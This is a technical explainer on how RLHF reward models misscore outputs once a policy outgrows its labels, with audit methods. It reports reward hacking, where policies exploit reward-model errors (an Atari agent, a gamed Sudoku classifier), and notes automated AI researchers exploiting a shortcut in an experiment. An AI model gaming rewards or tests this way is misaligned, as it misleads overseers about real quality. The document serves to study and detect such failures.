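# Reward models when the policy becomes better than anything its labelers judged

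## How a policy outgrows its labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output (an answer, an essay, a program) and returns one number rating how good the output is. Developers of language models use these scores for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. People judge a limited set of outputs, and the reward model learns to reproduce their judgements. The model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score stands in for the true reward, the real quality of an output, which developers care about but nobody observes in practice.

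Labelers judge the outputs that exist when they do the work. The policy keeps changing after that, and if training succeeds, it comes to write better outputs than any the labelers compared. The reward model has to score those too, without any labelled examples of what separates a good one from a very good one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward model should be accurate in situations the policy has never visited, but machine-learning models typically predict well only on inputs like the ones they trained on.

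### From preference pairs to a training signal

Labelers seldom give absolute marks. They see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, which people do more reliably than they hand out grades. Each judgement yields a preference pair, consisting of the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, and all the judged outputs together make up the labelled set. To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers output A to output B, for a prompt x, as

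P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the score gaps make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected output scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the chosen one pulls ahead. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and pass over the pairs only once to avoid overfitting.

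The formula for predicting preferences uses only the differences between scores for outputs to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so a score of 4.2 doesn't by itself measure how good an output is.

Then comes the policy. It samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, measured as KL divergence (a measure, in nats, of how far one output distribution has moved from another) and multiplied by a coefficient β. Zhao derives the policy that maximises score minus penalty:

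π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and y is an output. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0.1, one extra point multiplies an output's odds against another by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts probabilities in the same direction.

### Two programs that both run

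Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sells one concert seat if any seats remain. When the labels were collected, the policy was weak and many of its programs crashed, so labelers chose the ones that ran over the ones that crashed. Some months later, the policy writes two versions that both run. One checks whether a seat remains and then subtracts one from the count. The other does the same but first takes a lock, so that no second request can run between the check and the subtraction. The two versions behave identically with one customer at a time, but if two customers click at the same moment, the version without the lock can sell the last seat to both.

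The labelled quality range is the span of true quality from the worst output in the labelled set to the best. In this example it runs from a program that crashes to a plain program that works for one customer at a time. Outputs at least as good as the best labelled one form the upper tail, which includes the program with the lock. Overlap is a separate condition that holds when the outputs to be scored are of kinds that also occur in the labelled set. A mediocre program in a programming language that no labeler ever saw is within the quality range but lacks overlap. The program with the lock is better than anything in the labelled set, so it is outside the range, and it also lacks overlap because no labelled program contains a lock.

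Suppose the score is *a* points for running plus *b* points for holding a lock. Each labelled pair compares a running program with a crashing one, and none of these programs has a lock. The score gap in every pair is therefore *a*, and *b* has no effect on the fit. Three rules with *a* = 3 illustrate the consequences.

| Scoring rule | Probability given to the labelers' choice, every labelled pair | Probability given to the safe program, new pair |
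|---|---|---|
| 3 points for running | 95% | 50% |
| 3 points for running, 1 more for a lock | 95% | 73% |
| 3 points for running, 1 fewer for a lock | 95% | 27% |

The rules fit the labels equally well, and a held-out test set from the same round of labelling would not separate them either. Validation accuracy on such a set therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is suitable for a stronger policy. A reward model could plausibly dock a point for a lock, because locks add lines and the model may score shorter code slightly higher.

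Zhao proves the general version. If the training data never touch some region of inputs, two labellings can agree everywhere else and be opposite in that region. A learner that sees only the training data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The proof assumes that any labelling of the untouched region is possible, but a reward model built on a pretrained language model already favours some labellings over others. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write reward modelling as a product of two factors, the likelihood of the labels given the reward model and a prior over reward models. The prior stands for everything in the training setup that favours some reward models over others. Where the likelihood is flat, as it is in *b*, the prior determines which reward model is learned, so the practical question is whether the prior favours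 accurate ones.

An older experiment suggests that reward models trained on the same labels can judge new outputs differently depending on their pretraining seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fitted 25 reward models to the same labels, starting from five pretrained copies of T5 that differed only in their random seed. The models were about equally accurate on held-out summaries from the labelled distribution (71.4% on average at the largest of the three sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But when picking the best of 16 new summaries, two reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, and their rankings drifted further apart as reinforcement learning went on. These were small models, and picking a different favourite among 16 similar summaries may matter little. The experiment also does not establish that the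 disputed outputs were better than the labelled ones. It does show that what the table above describes can happen in practice when only the random seed differs.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) provides a closer counterpart for code. It trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model only on pairs that differ in functional correctness, then tested it on pairs that differ in other qualities. The model ranked 90.3% of correctness pairs correctly, 75.6% of security pairs, 62.3% of readability pairs and 58.8% of speed pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The same model trained on all the criteria reached 93.3% on security, 86.1% on readability and 83.7% on speed. So a good deal carried over from correctness to security, but little to speed. Even the security figure may overstate what the prior contributed. As the paper points out, programmers often improve other qualities in the same change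 that fixes a bug, so the correctness pairs held some information about security, whereas the crash-or-run pairs in the example hold none about locks. Most of the test pairs also came from human-written code, so the figures show how the model handles unfamiliar distinctions, not how it handles a policy that has improved.

A policy can get worse at a quality that its reward leaves out. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports a case in which the reward came only from unit tests of functionality, and the models became strong on correctness but notably worse on security. That reward was a set of tests rather than a learned model, but the result is still relevant to *b*.

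### Missing labels, bad labels and exploits

A reward model can misscore outputs from late in training for quite different reasons. Someone repairing the model needs to tell these reasons apart, but the usual terms don't separate them. Zhao, for example, treats reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift, which is mathematically defensible but too broad a category to guide repairs.

Sometimes labels are missing because the labelers never saw the outputs, even though they could have judged them. Any experienced programmer who compared the two seat-selling functions with simultaneous customers in mind would choose the one with the lock, but nobody asked one to compare them. Missing labels like these are the subject here.

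In other cases labelers cannot judge the output. For example, the policy might replace the lock with a scheme that is correct only if the processor makes its writes visible in a certain order. Most labelers could not tell whether it works, and would go by the comments and the tidiness of the code. Labels on such outputs exist but are unreliable, and collecting more from the same people would repeat the same mistakes.

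An exploit, by contrast, is an output that the search for high scores finds *because* the reward model overrates it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* shows this on an Atari game, where a new agent was trained from scratch against a frozen, fully trained reward model. The agent's score from the reward model climbed while its score in the game plummeted. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), a classifier learned to tell valid Sudoku strings from invalid ones, with 96.5% accuracy on held-out examples. When a policy was trained against this classifier, the reward implied that more than 80% of the policy's continuations were valid, but fewer than 10% were. Those outputs were unfamiliar to the classifier, as the locked program is unfamiliar to the reward model, but they were also bad, so the classifier did not need to learn finer distinctions among excellent Sudokus.

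In a real training run, these causes occur together. A reward model that happens to give a point for a lock may give the same point for a lock that the program declares but never acquires, so missing labels can make an exploit possible. A policy that has surpassed the best labelled output may also go on to produce work that the labelers can't follow. An auditor can often tell the causes apart by giving a suspicious pair of programs to a careful expert with enough time. If the higher-scoring program is plainly broken, an exploit is likely. If both programs are decent and the expert is confident that the reward model ranked them in the wrong order, labels are probably missing. If the expert reverses the verdict after seeing one of the programs fail, the pair was too hard for the expert to judge reliably. The diagnosis matters because repeatedly collecting new labels from the same labelers as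 the policy improves directly fixes only the problem of missing labels.

### Why better outputs are a special kind of unfamiliar output

Training deliberately moves a policy away from its labelled data, whereas most distribution shift is accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and a diagnostic model trained on the old one starts to make mistakes. The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that one *wants* to leave that point wherever one can be confident of gaining reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes how responses gradually come to differ from the reward model's training data and scores become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. The same mismatch can arise without optimization against the reward model if a team reuses last year's labels with a stronger pretrained model.

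In the seat-selling example, the unlabelled coefficient strongly affects how often the policy writes the lock. Suppose the starting policy writes it once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise writes the plain version. With β = 0.1 and a reward model that gives the lock one extra point, the optimal policy writes it 18% of the time. If the reward model takes a point away instead, the optimal policy writes it about once in two billion attempts. Both reward models fitted the labels equally well. A ranking mistake among the best programs does more harm than one among the crashing programs, because the policy ends up producing whatever the reward model ranks highest.

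Drawing many more samples from the old policy and labelling the best would do little to fix this. A thousand samples from that starting policy have about a 1% chance of including a locked program. More generally, Eisenstein and colleagues quote an upper bound for drawing n samples and keeping the highest-scoring one: the resulting distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the policy that produced the samples. That comes to 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 8.2 for ten thousand, so each further tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3. Reinforcement learning is not subject to this bound because it samples from a policy that changes during training, rather than from the fixed old one, so outputs that were rare at one stage become common a few stages later.

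The same shortage arises in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that when the pairs lack outputs of high true reward, the data may not determine the reward for such outputs at all.

 

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) recommends selecting data that includes enough high-reward outputs as well as clear preferences. The choice of prompts also helps somewhat. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) sorted 1,500 instructions into three quality groups, sampled several responses to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and found that the model's best responses were better when the instructions were better. Better instructions therefore improve the best responses the old policy can supply, but they won't make it write a lock often if it hardly ever does.

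The case for optimism is that a model pretrained on large amounts of code, and on what programmers have written about it, may already represent the difference between safe and unsafe concurrency. The labels would then only need to point to good code, not teach the model what it is. This is consistent with the 75.6% on security that Paul and colleagues got from correctness labels, and with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

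## Measuring how much output lies above the labels, and what errors there cost

How much this matters for a given run depends on how far the policy's outputs exceed the labelled outputs in quality. The reward model's scores can't measure this, because they can rise whether or not the outputs improve. Experts can measure it by comparing outputs directly, and a few hundred comparisons at each checkpoint are enough to detect when the policy moves above the labelled quality range.

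### Comparing new outputs with the best labelled one

The simplest measurement is a blind comparison. For each of a few hundred prompts in the labeled set, the auditor takes the output that labelers liked best, samples one output from the current policy, shuffles the two and asks an expert which is better. The result is the share of prompts on which the expert prefers the policy's output. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

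That share needs a baseline, because even an unchanged policy will sometimes beat every labelled output. Suppose labelers judged m outputs per prompt, and the new policy is equivalent to drawing n samples from the same source and keeping the one that is truly best. Each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best, so the new policy beats every labelled output with probability n/(n + m). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves the case of m = 1, where the best of n samples beats one ordinary sample with probability n/(n + 1). With four labelled outputs per prompt, an unchanged policy (n = 1) beats all four 20% of the time. With a single preference pair per prompt, it beats both outputs 33% of the time, so an auditor who has one pair per prompt and measures 30% has seen no sign of progress.

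Pairs of current outputs bear more directly on training. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms such as GRPO score several outputs to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so what counts is how the reward model orders current outputs against one another. If only one output of a pair beats the best labelled output, the labels still help, since the reward model has seen work as good as the loser. If both do, the reward model has to order two outputs from the upper tail. The auditor can measure the share of such pairs by sampling two outputs per prompt instead of one. In the counting example, one new output fails to beat the labels with probability m/(m + n) and both fail with probability m/(m + 2n), so both succeed with probability 1 − 2m/(m + n) + m/(m + 2n). For m = 4:

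| Samples the new policy picks from (n) | One current output beats all four labelled ones | Both outputs of a current pair do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 71% |
| 64 | 94% | 91% |

At 16 samples, most of the comparisons that drive training are already between two outputs above the labels. Squaring the share of single outputs above the labels underestimates the share of such comparisons (4% instead of 7% in the top row), because on prompts where the labelled outputs are weak, both new outputs tend to beat them.

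Solving the formula for n gives n = mp/(1 − p), where p is the measured share. A policy that beats all four labelled outputs 80% of the time is therefore as good as perfect selection among 16 samples from the old policy. This conversion fails if the team has switched to a stronger base model, because the old and new outputs then come from different sources and a new draw is no longer equally likely to be the best. If ordinary samples from the stronger model beat all four labelled outputs on 95% of prompts, the formula gives n = 76, although nobody selected anything. Even 76 samples from the old policy might include nothing like the new outputs, and if the old model never writes the lock, no value of n will produce it.

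Both shares cover only prompts in the labelled set, and they count a trivial improvement the same as a large one. If labelers picked the wrong favourite, it is easier to beat than the real best output would be. Ties also distort the count. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the best of any number of its samples wins at most 75% of comparisons against a single sample, with a tie counted as half. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has an example that levels off at the same figure. The comparison also checks only whether outputs fall within the labels' range of quality, not whether they resemble the labelled outputs, so mediocre outputs of an unfamiliar kind seem safely covered.

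### Accuracy by quality band

A high share of upper-tail pairs means only that the reward model's task is hard. To measure how well the model does it, the auditor has experts judge pairs of current outputs, sorts the pairs into bands by quality, and computes how often the reward model agrees with the experts in each band. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward-model accuracy was much lower on pairs from a strong model than on pairs from a weak one.

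Part of such a drop can come from the experts' own errors. Experts find two excellent outputs harder to tell apart than two poor ones, and their mistakes are counted as errors by the reward model. For example, a reward model might be right 80% of the time in every band, while the experts are right 95% of the time on poor pairs and 70% on excellent ones. If the model's mistakes are independent of the experts', measured accuracy falls from 77% to 62% even though the model is equally good on both. A second, independent set of expert judgements on the same pairs shows how much of the drop comes from expert error.

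Sorting by true quality has another weakness. A bad output with a very high score lands in a low band, where it looks like one more mistake among outputs that hardly matter, yet the policy will move towards it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort by score instead. They rank the outputs to one prompt by score, write u for an output's position in that ranking (0 for the lowest, 1 for the highest), and write Q(u) for the average true reward at that position. If a system draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, the average true reward of what it returns is

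V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The weight N·u^(N−1) is concentrated near u = 1. At N = 64, about half the outputs the system returns come from the top 1% of scores, so Q in that 1% largely determines the result. If outputs in the highest band have a lower average true reward than the whole pool, selecting heavily on the score does worse than picking at random.

Gui and colleagues checked 13 learned reward models on five tasks with known right answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, responses with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than the average response. All six were on the same Python programming task, and one involved a large reward model, Nemotron-340B. But the top-band statistic and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a cap on N would help (areas under the ROC curve of 0.983 and 0.972, where 1 is perfect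 and 0.5 is guessing). On this evidence, a team with a good overall accuracy figure would learn little more from measuring the top band.

I would not carry that reassurance over to a policy that has outgrown its labels.

In these tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so there is no level above "right" for the reward model to score incorrectly, and the results cover only the 32 responses in each pool. In one of the paper's simulations, where scoring noise was largest on the worst outputs, a reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and heavy selection still lowered true reward. Input format can also matter. One 8-billion-parameter reward model chose well among maths answers up to N = 64 when given the question and answer together, but its choices got worse after N = 4 when it was given the answer alone. Hiding the question while keeping the chat layout didn't reproduce the failure,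 which points to the layout as a possible cause. An audit should therefore format its inputs exactly as the training run does.

### Distance from the starting policy

Measuring KL divergence costs almost nothing compared with paying experts to compare outputs. The training code samples outputs from the current policy, takes each output's log probability under that policy minus its log probability under the starting policy, and averages the differences. Lambert notes that researchers follow this number closely, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. Lambert also notes that different training methods produce different amounts of KL divergence. A value that is normal for one method may therefore be a sign of a problem in another.

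KL divergence increases with any change in the policy, including changes that don't improve its output. If the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with a particular phrase and the trained policy opens every answer with it, that change alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Picking the truly best of a thousand samples adds only 5.9 nats. KL also depends on the starting policy. When a team trains a new base model against last year's labels, KL is zero at the start of training, even if every output is already better than anything in the labelled set.

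A coverage coefficient reacts more strongly to outputs that used to be rare. For one prompt it is

C = average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over outputs y from the trained policy π

where π₀ is the starting policy. C is 1 if nothing has changed. For the best of n samples it is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The coefficient is useful because it links errors measured before training to errors after it. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

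average error on the trained policy's outputs ≤ √(C · ε²)

The seat-selling example shows how much KL and C can differ. Training at β = 0.1 with one extra point for the lock raised the locked program's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 18%. The KL is 1.6 nats, slightly less than the 1.8 for picking the best of 16 samples, but C is about 3,300, against 8 for the best of 16. If the reward model is exactly right about the plain program and one point off about the locked one, its mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.00001, which an ordinary validation set would almost certainly miss. On the trained policy's outputs, its average error is 0.18 points, which matches √(3,300 × 0.00001).

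A better way of selecting outputs doesn't avoid this in general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every method that samples from the starting policy and looks at the scores, some combination of true reward and reward model leaves the method at least ¼√(C · ε²) short of a policy with coverage coefficient C (for C of 16 or more). This is a worst case, and an actual reward model may do much better.

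An audit of the reward model should use the policy that produced the labelled outputs as the denominator of C, if that differs from the starting policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) set the problem up this way in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Single-policy concentrability requires the labels to cover only the good policy that training aims for, while all-policy concentrability requires them to cover every policy that training might reach, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Methods that simply maximise the score generally have only the all-policy guarantee, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to change this.

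C is hard to use with long outputs. If training makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole output is 1.05^500, or about 40 billion, and a handful of samples can dominate any estimate of the average. C also treats any two different texts as unrelated, so a familiar program with its variables renamed counts as poorly covered, even though any reasonable reward model would give it the same score. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition that accounts for generalization. For each reward model in a given class, it divides the error on the policy's outputs by the error on the labelled data, then takes the largest ratio. This ratio stays small if every reward model that fits the labels is also accurate on the new outputs. For the three scoring rules in the seat-selling table it is infinite, because rules that fit the labels perfectly still disagree about the lock. Nobody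 can compute this ratio for a real reward model, since it requires the true reward.

None of these coefficients measures whether the new outputs are better. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, which does depend on quality. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining success, can predict this coverage poorly. An auditor can estimate it by having experts judge many samples from the starting policy and counting those that beat the best labelled output, but for the locked program that would take on the order of 100,000 samples.

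### What ranking errors at the top cost

Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens to the trained policy when much of the output lies above the labels and the reward model ranks it badly. They start from the optimal policy π ∝ π₀ · e^(r/β), where a small penalty weight β means hard optimization. They then write the score r as a function of the true reward r*, so that r = f(r*). The reward model is correct if f(r*) = r* and ranks all outputs in reverse order if f(r*) = 1 − r*.

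Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the scores do too. A true reward of 0.9 then means "better than 90% of what the starting policy writes", and the trained policy's average true reward equals its win rate, the chance that one of its outputs beats a fresh output from the starting policy. Before training, an output's score u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the probability at u by e^(u/β), and dividing by the total, β(e^(1/β) − 1), makes the probabilities add up to one again. The inverse function f⁻¹ turns a score back into the true reward behind it, so

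win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1) − log(β(e^(1/β) − 1))

KL doesn't depend on f. For β of 0.1 or less, it is very close to log(1/β) − 1. At β = 0.1, a correct reward model and a completely backwards one both move the policy by 1.30 nats, but the win rate is 0.900 with the correct model and 0.100 with the backwards one.

The table lists the win rate for a correct reward model and three faulty ones. One faulty model orders the top 10% of outputs at random, one reverses the order of the top 10%, and one orders the top 10% correctly but reverses the order of everything below.

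| β | KL (nats) | Correct | Top 10% in random order | Top 10% reversed | Only the top 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
| 0.04 | 2.22 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.893 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.919 | 0.974 |
| 0.005 | 4.30 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

Reversing the *worst* 10% at β = 0.1 lowers the win rate by about one millionth. At that setting, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top tenth of scores and 0.008% from the bottom tenth, so mistakes at the bottom rarely matter.

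With the top 10% reversed, the win rate rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing, which is over-optimization. If the reversed region is a small top fraction c, the formula puts the peak at a KL of about log(1/c), which is 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. A short run may never reach the region where its reward model is wrong. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming evenly spread rewards. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores can change the average result of picking the best of 16 by at most 15% of the reward's range, and the best of 64 by at most 47%.

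Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization arises primarily from inaccuracy in the high-reward region. The table supports the narrower claim that errors there prevent further gains. If a reward model reverses the ranking of the top 10% of outputs, the win rate never falls below 0.90 after reaching it, however hard one optimizes, because the outputs the model scores highest are still at the 90th percentile. The model would have to reverse more than half the range to make the policy worse than its starting point. At β = 0.005, the policy trained with the top 10% reversed loses to the starting policy in 9.5% of comparisons, compared with 0.5% under a correct reward model.

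Missing labels also don't necessarily produce a reversal. If the reward model can't tell excellent outputs apart, the random-order column is the better guide, and there the win rate levels off at 0.95 without falling. A team watching for a drop in quality would see none, even though the policy had stopped improving while its score kept rising.

The last column shows why the labels that matter change during a run. At 1.30 nats, a reward model that is right only about the top 10% is far worse than one that has the top 10% backwards, but at 2.91 nats it is better. Early on, the policy needs a reward that separates poor outputs from decent ones. Old labels provide this, but it becomes almost useless later in the run.

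### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

Assuming an even spread of true reward is not very restrictive, because any measure of quality without ties can be converted to percentiles. But percentiles compress differences at the top. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile adds only 0.009 to the win rate, even if it is the difference between a program that oversells seats and one that doesn't. The table therefore understates the losses for a team that cares about such differences. The even spread of *scores* is a separate assumption, and real scores often look more like a bell curve. With a correct reward model and normally distributed scores, the same four KL values give win rates of 0.873, 0.932, 0.956 and 0.981, about one to three points lower than in the table. Reversing the top 10% still leads to a win rate of 0.90 in the limit, because the limit depends only on which outputs rank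 highest, but the peak can move.

The assumption that the score depends only on true reward is a more serious problem. It implies that two equally bad programs always get the same score, but a real reward model may rate one of them highly because of its tidy comments. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's outputs are bad in this way and take up the top 1% of scores. The same exponential weighting then makes them 9.5% of the trained policy's outputs at β = 0.1, 39% at β = 0.02 and 86% at β = 0.005. The floor of 0.90 no longer holds, and the policy can end up worse than where it began. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with noisier scores for worse outputs, selecting the highest-scoring outputs did give worse results than selecting at random, even though the noise was normally distributed. Noise with heavier tails can cause problems even when it is unrelated to quality. The theorem therefore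 quantifies the loss from wrong orderings among good outputs, but exploits need a separate check.

Finally, the theorem compares a fixed starting policy with an optimum that real training may not reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path that policy-gradient training takes. In their simplest case, where outputs share no features, training changes an output's log-odds in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score. The log-odds of an output that starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore barely change at first, whatever its score. A real run could end long before the lock's probability reached the 18% it has under the optimal policy, and a wrong score for the lock would then have done no harm.

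The proof covers errors on rare outputs only if their starting probability is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an output rare enough to be covered in a short run can be too common to be covered in a long one. The proof also assumes a very simple setting, with one prompt, exact gradients and a linear model. In a large network, an update that favours other careful concurrent code might also raise the probability of the lock.

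The same analysis includes a case where errors in scoring outputs below the best one matter. Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre and more common one 0.8, and all others −1. Training with these correct rewards moved the policy to the mediocre output, where it stalled. When the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one. If plain seat-selling programs are common and locked ones rare, a policy might therefore learn to write locked programs sooner when the reward model underrates the plain ones.

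They used this to design an accuracy measure that doesn't penalise a misranked pair when the rejected output scores below the policy's average, since training won't favour such an output. Then they trained four small language models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. Their measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than plain accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise found that different reward models worked best for different starting policies, and that the most accurate one wasn't always the most effective. Accuracy in the top band is worth measuring, but it can't be expected to rank reward models reliably by the policies they produce.

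The starting policy also changes when a team trains in rounds. After a round equivalent to picking the best of 16, half of the new policy's outputs lie in what was the top 4% for the old one. A ranking error confined to that 4% did little harm in the first round, but in the second it affects half of what the policy writes. Collecting fresh labels in each round helps counter this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds with a known true reward and found that over-optimization shrank from one round to the next as the reward models improved, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original base policy was the most robust choice, but it left the policy less flexibility in what it could learn.

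## Testing the reward model on outputs better than those it was trained on

A held-out-by-quality test can find some of a reward model's ranking errors before the policy begins to produce the outputs it misranks. Comparing the reward model with experts on current outputs finds these errors only afterward. In the test, the auditor trains a reward model on pairs of outputs from a weak generator and measures how well it ranks pairs from a stronger one, which stands in for the policy some months later. The weak generator is usually an old checkpoint of the policy, and the stronger one can be the current checkpoint or another model that already writes better outputs.

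### Training on weak pairs, testing on strong ones

The test takes five steps:

1. Split a set of prompts into a training part and a test part.
2. For every prompt, sample several outputs from each generator and form pairs, always with both outputs of a pair from the same generator.
3. Have experts judge the outputs. On the test prompts, keep only strong pairs in which both outputs beat the best weak output to the same prompt, and drop prompts that have no such pair.
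4. Train one reward model on weak pairs only and a second on a mix of weak and strong pairs, with the same total number of pairs.
5. Measure both reward models on the weak and the strong pairs of the test prompts.

Every test prompt supplies both weak and strong pairs, so harder questions can't explain a difference in accuracy. The filter in step 3 is needed because many of the strong generator's outputs are no better than the weak generator's best.

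The second reward model is there because strong pairs may be harder to rank for any model, including one that has seen plenty of them. Suppose the results look like this:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on weak pairs | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pairs only | 80% | 62% |
| Weak and strong pairs | 79% | 70% |

The weak-only model's accuracy falls 18 points between weak and strong pairs, while the accuracy of the model trained on both falls 9. Labels on strong outputs would recover 8 of the 18 points. The remaining 10 have another cause, such as pairs very close in quality or mistakes by the experts. With 1,000 strong pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so a gap of 8 is large enough to take seriously.

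Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, made the same kind of comparison for 69 distribution shifts, training LLaMA reward models on one kind of data and testing them on another. They report a ratio called elicitation, the accuracy of the model trained on the old data divided by the best accuracy that training on the new data achieves. In the example, elicitation would be 62/70, or 89%, but coin flips would get 50/70, or 71%. Subtracting 50 points for guessing from both accuracies gives 12/20, or 60%, which is a fairer summary. Clymer and colleagues also found that mixing old data into the new usually made the reference model worse, so a third reward model trained only on strong pairs is worth adding if training takes little compute.

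The training set of weaker outputs must not include any from stronger models. On some of the distribution shifts Clymer and colleagues tested, just six examples from the new distribution in a training set of 650 completely changed how the reward model generalized. A few outputs from a stronger model, left over from an earlier project, could therefore make a reward model pass a test it would otherwise fail.

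The labels on the strong test pairs matter most, and ordinary labelers may not be accurate enough to provide them. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to watch pairs of Atari games and pick the better performance. Even with six votes per pair and undecided pairs removed, the workers' rankings agreed with the real game scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Where possible, the auditor should check outputs by running them. For the seat-selling programs, that means sending thousands of simultaneous requests and counting how many seats each version sells.

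Another way to get a pair whose label is certain is to damage a strong output, for instance by deleting the lock and changing nothing else. Such pairs test only for flaws that someone thought of, so they can supplement natural pairs but can't replace them. It also helps if different experts label the test pairs and the second reward model's training pairs. Otherwise the second model can learn the experts' habits, which makes the weak-only model look worse by comparison than it is.

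### Cues that can pass for quality

A reward model can rank strong pairs correctly by relying on a feature other than quality, such as length. If the better output is the longer one in 70% of the strong pairs, a model that always prefers the longer output scores 70%. The auditor can compute accuracy separately for pairs in which the better output is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, then average the two, which lowers that model's score to 50%.

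Clymer and colleagues built an extreme version of this control. In their training pairs the better response was always the shorter one, and in their test pairs it was always the longer one. The fine-tuned reward model got nearly every test pair wrong. It kept making the mistake even after they replaced 10% of the training examples with pairs in which the longer response was better.

Style is harder to separate from quality, since a careful programmer often writes both better comments and better code. A useful baseline is a small classifier that gets only surface features, such as the number of headings, lists and comments. If it ranks strong pairs nearly as well as the reward model does, the test has not shown that the reward model recognises anything beyond those features. A second baseline, which needs no training, picks the output with the higher average log probability per token under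 the pretrained model.

If a test pair contains one output from a weak model and one from a strong model, a reward model can score well by recognising which model wrote which output, because the strong model's output is nearly always better. Automated AI researchers have exploited this shortcut in a weak-to-strong experiment. Taking both outputs in each pair from the same model removes it. Repeating the test with two or three strong models also shows whether a result is specific to one of them.

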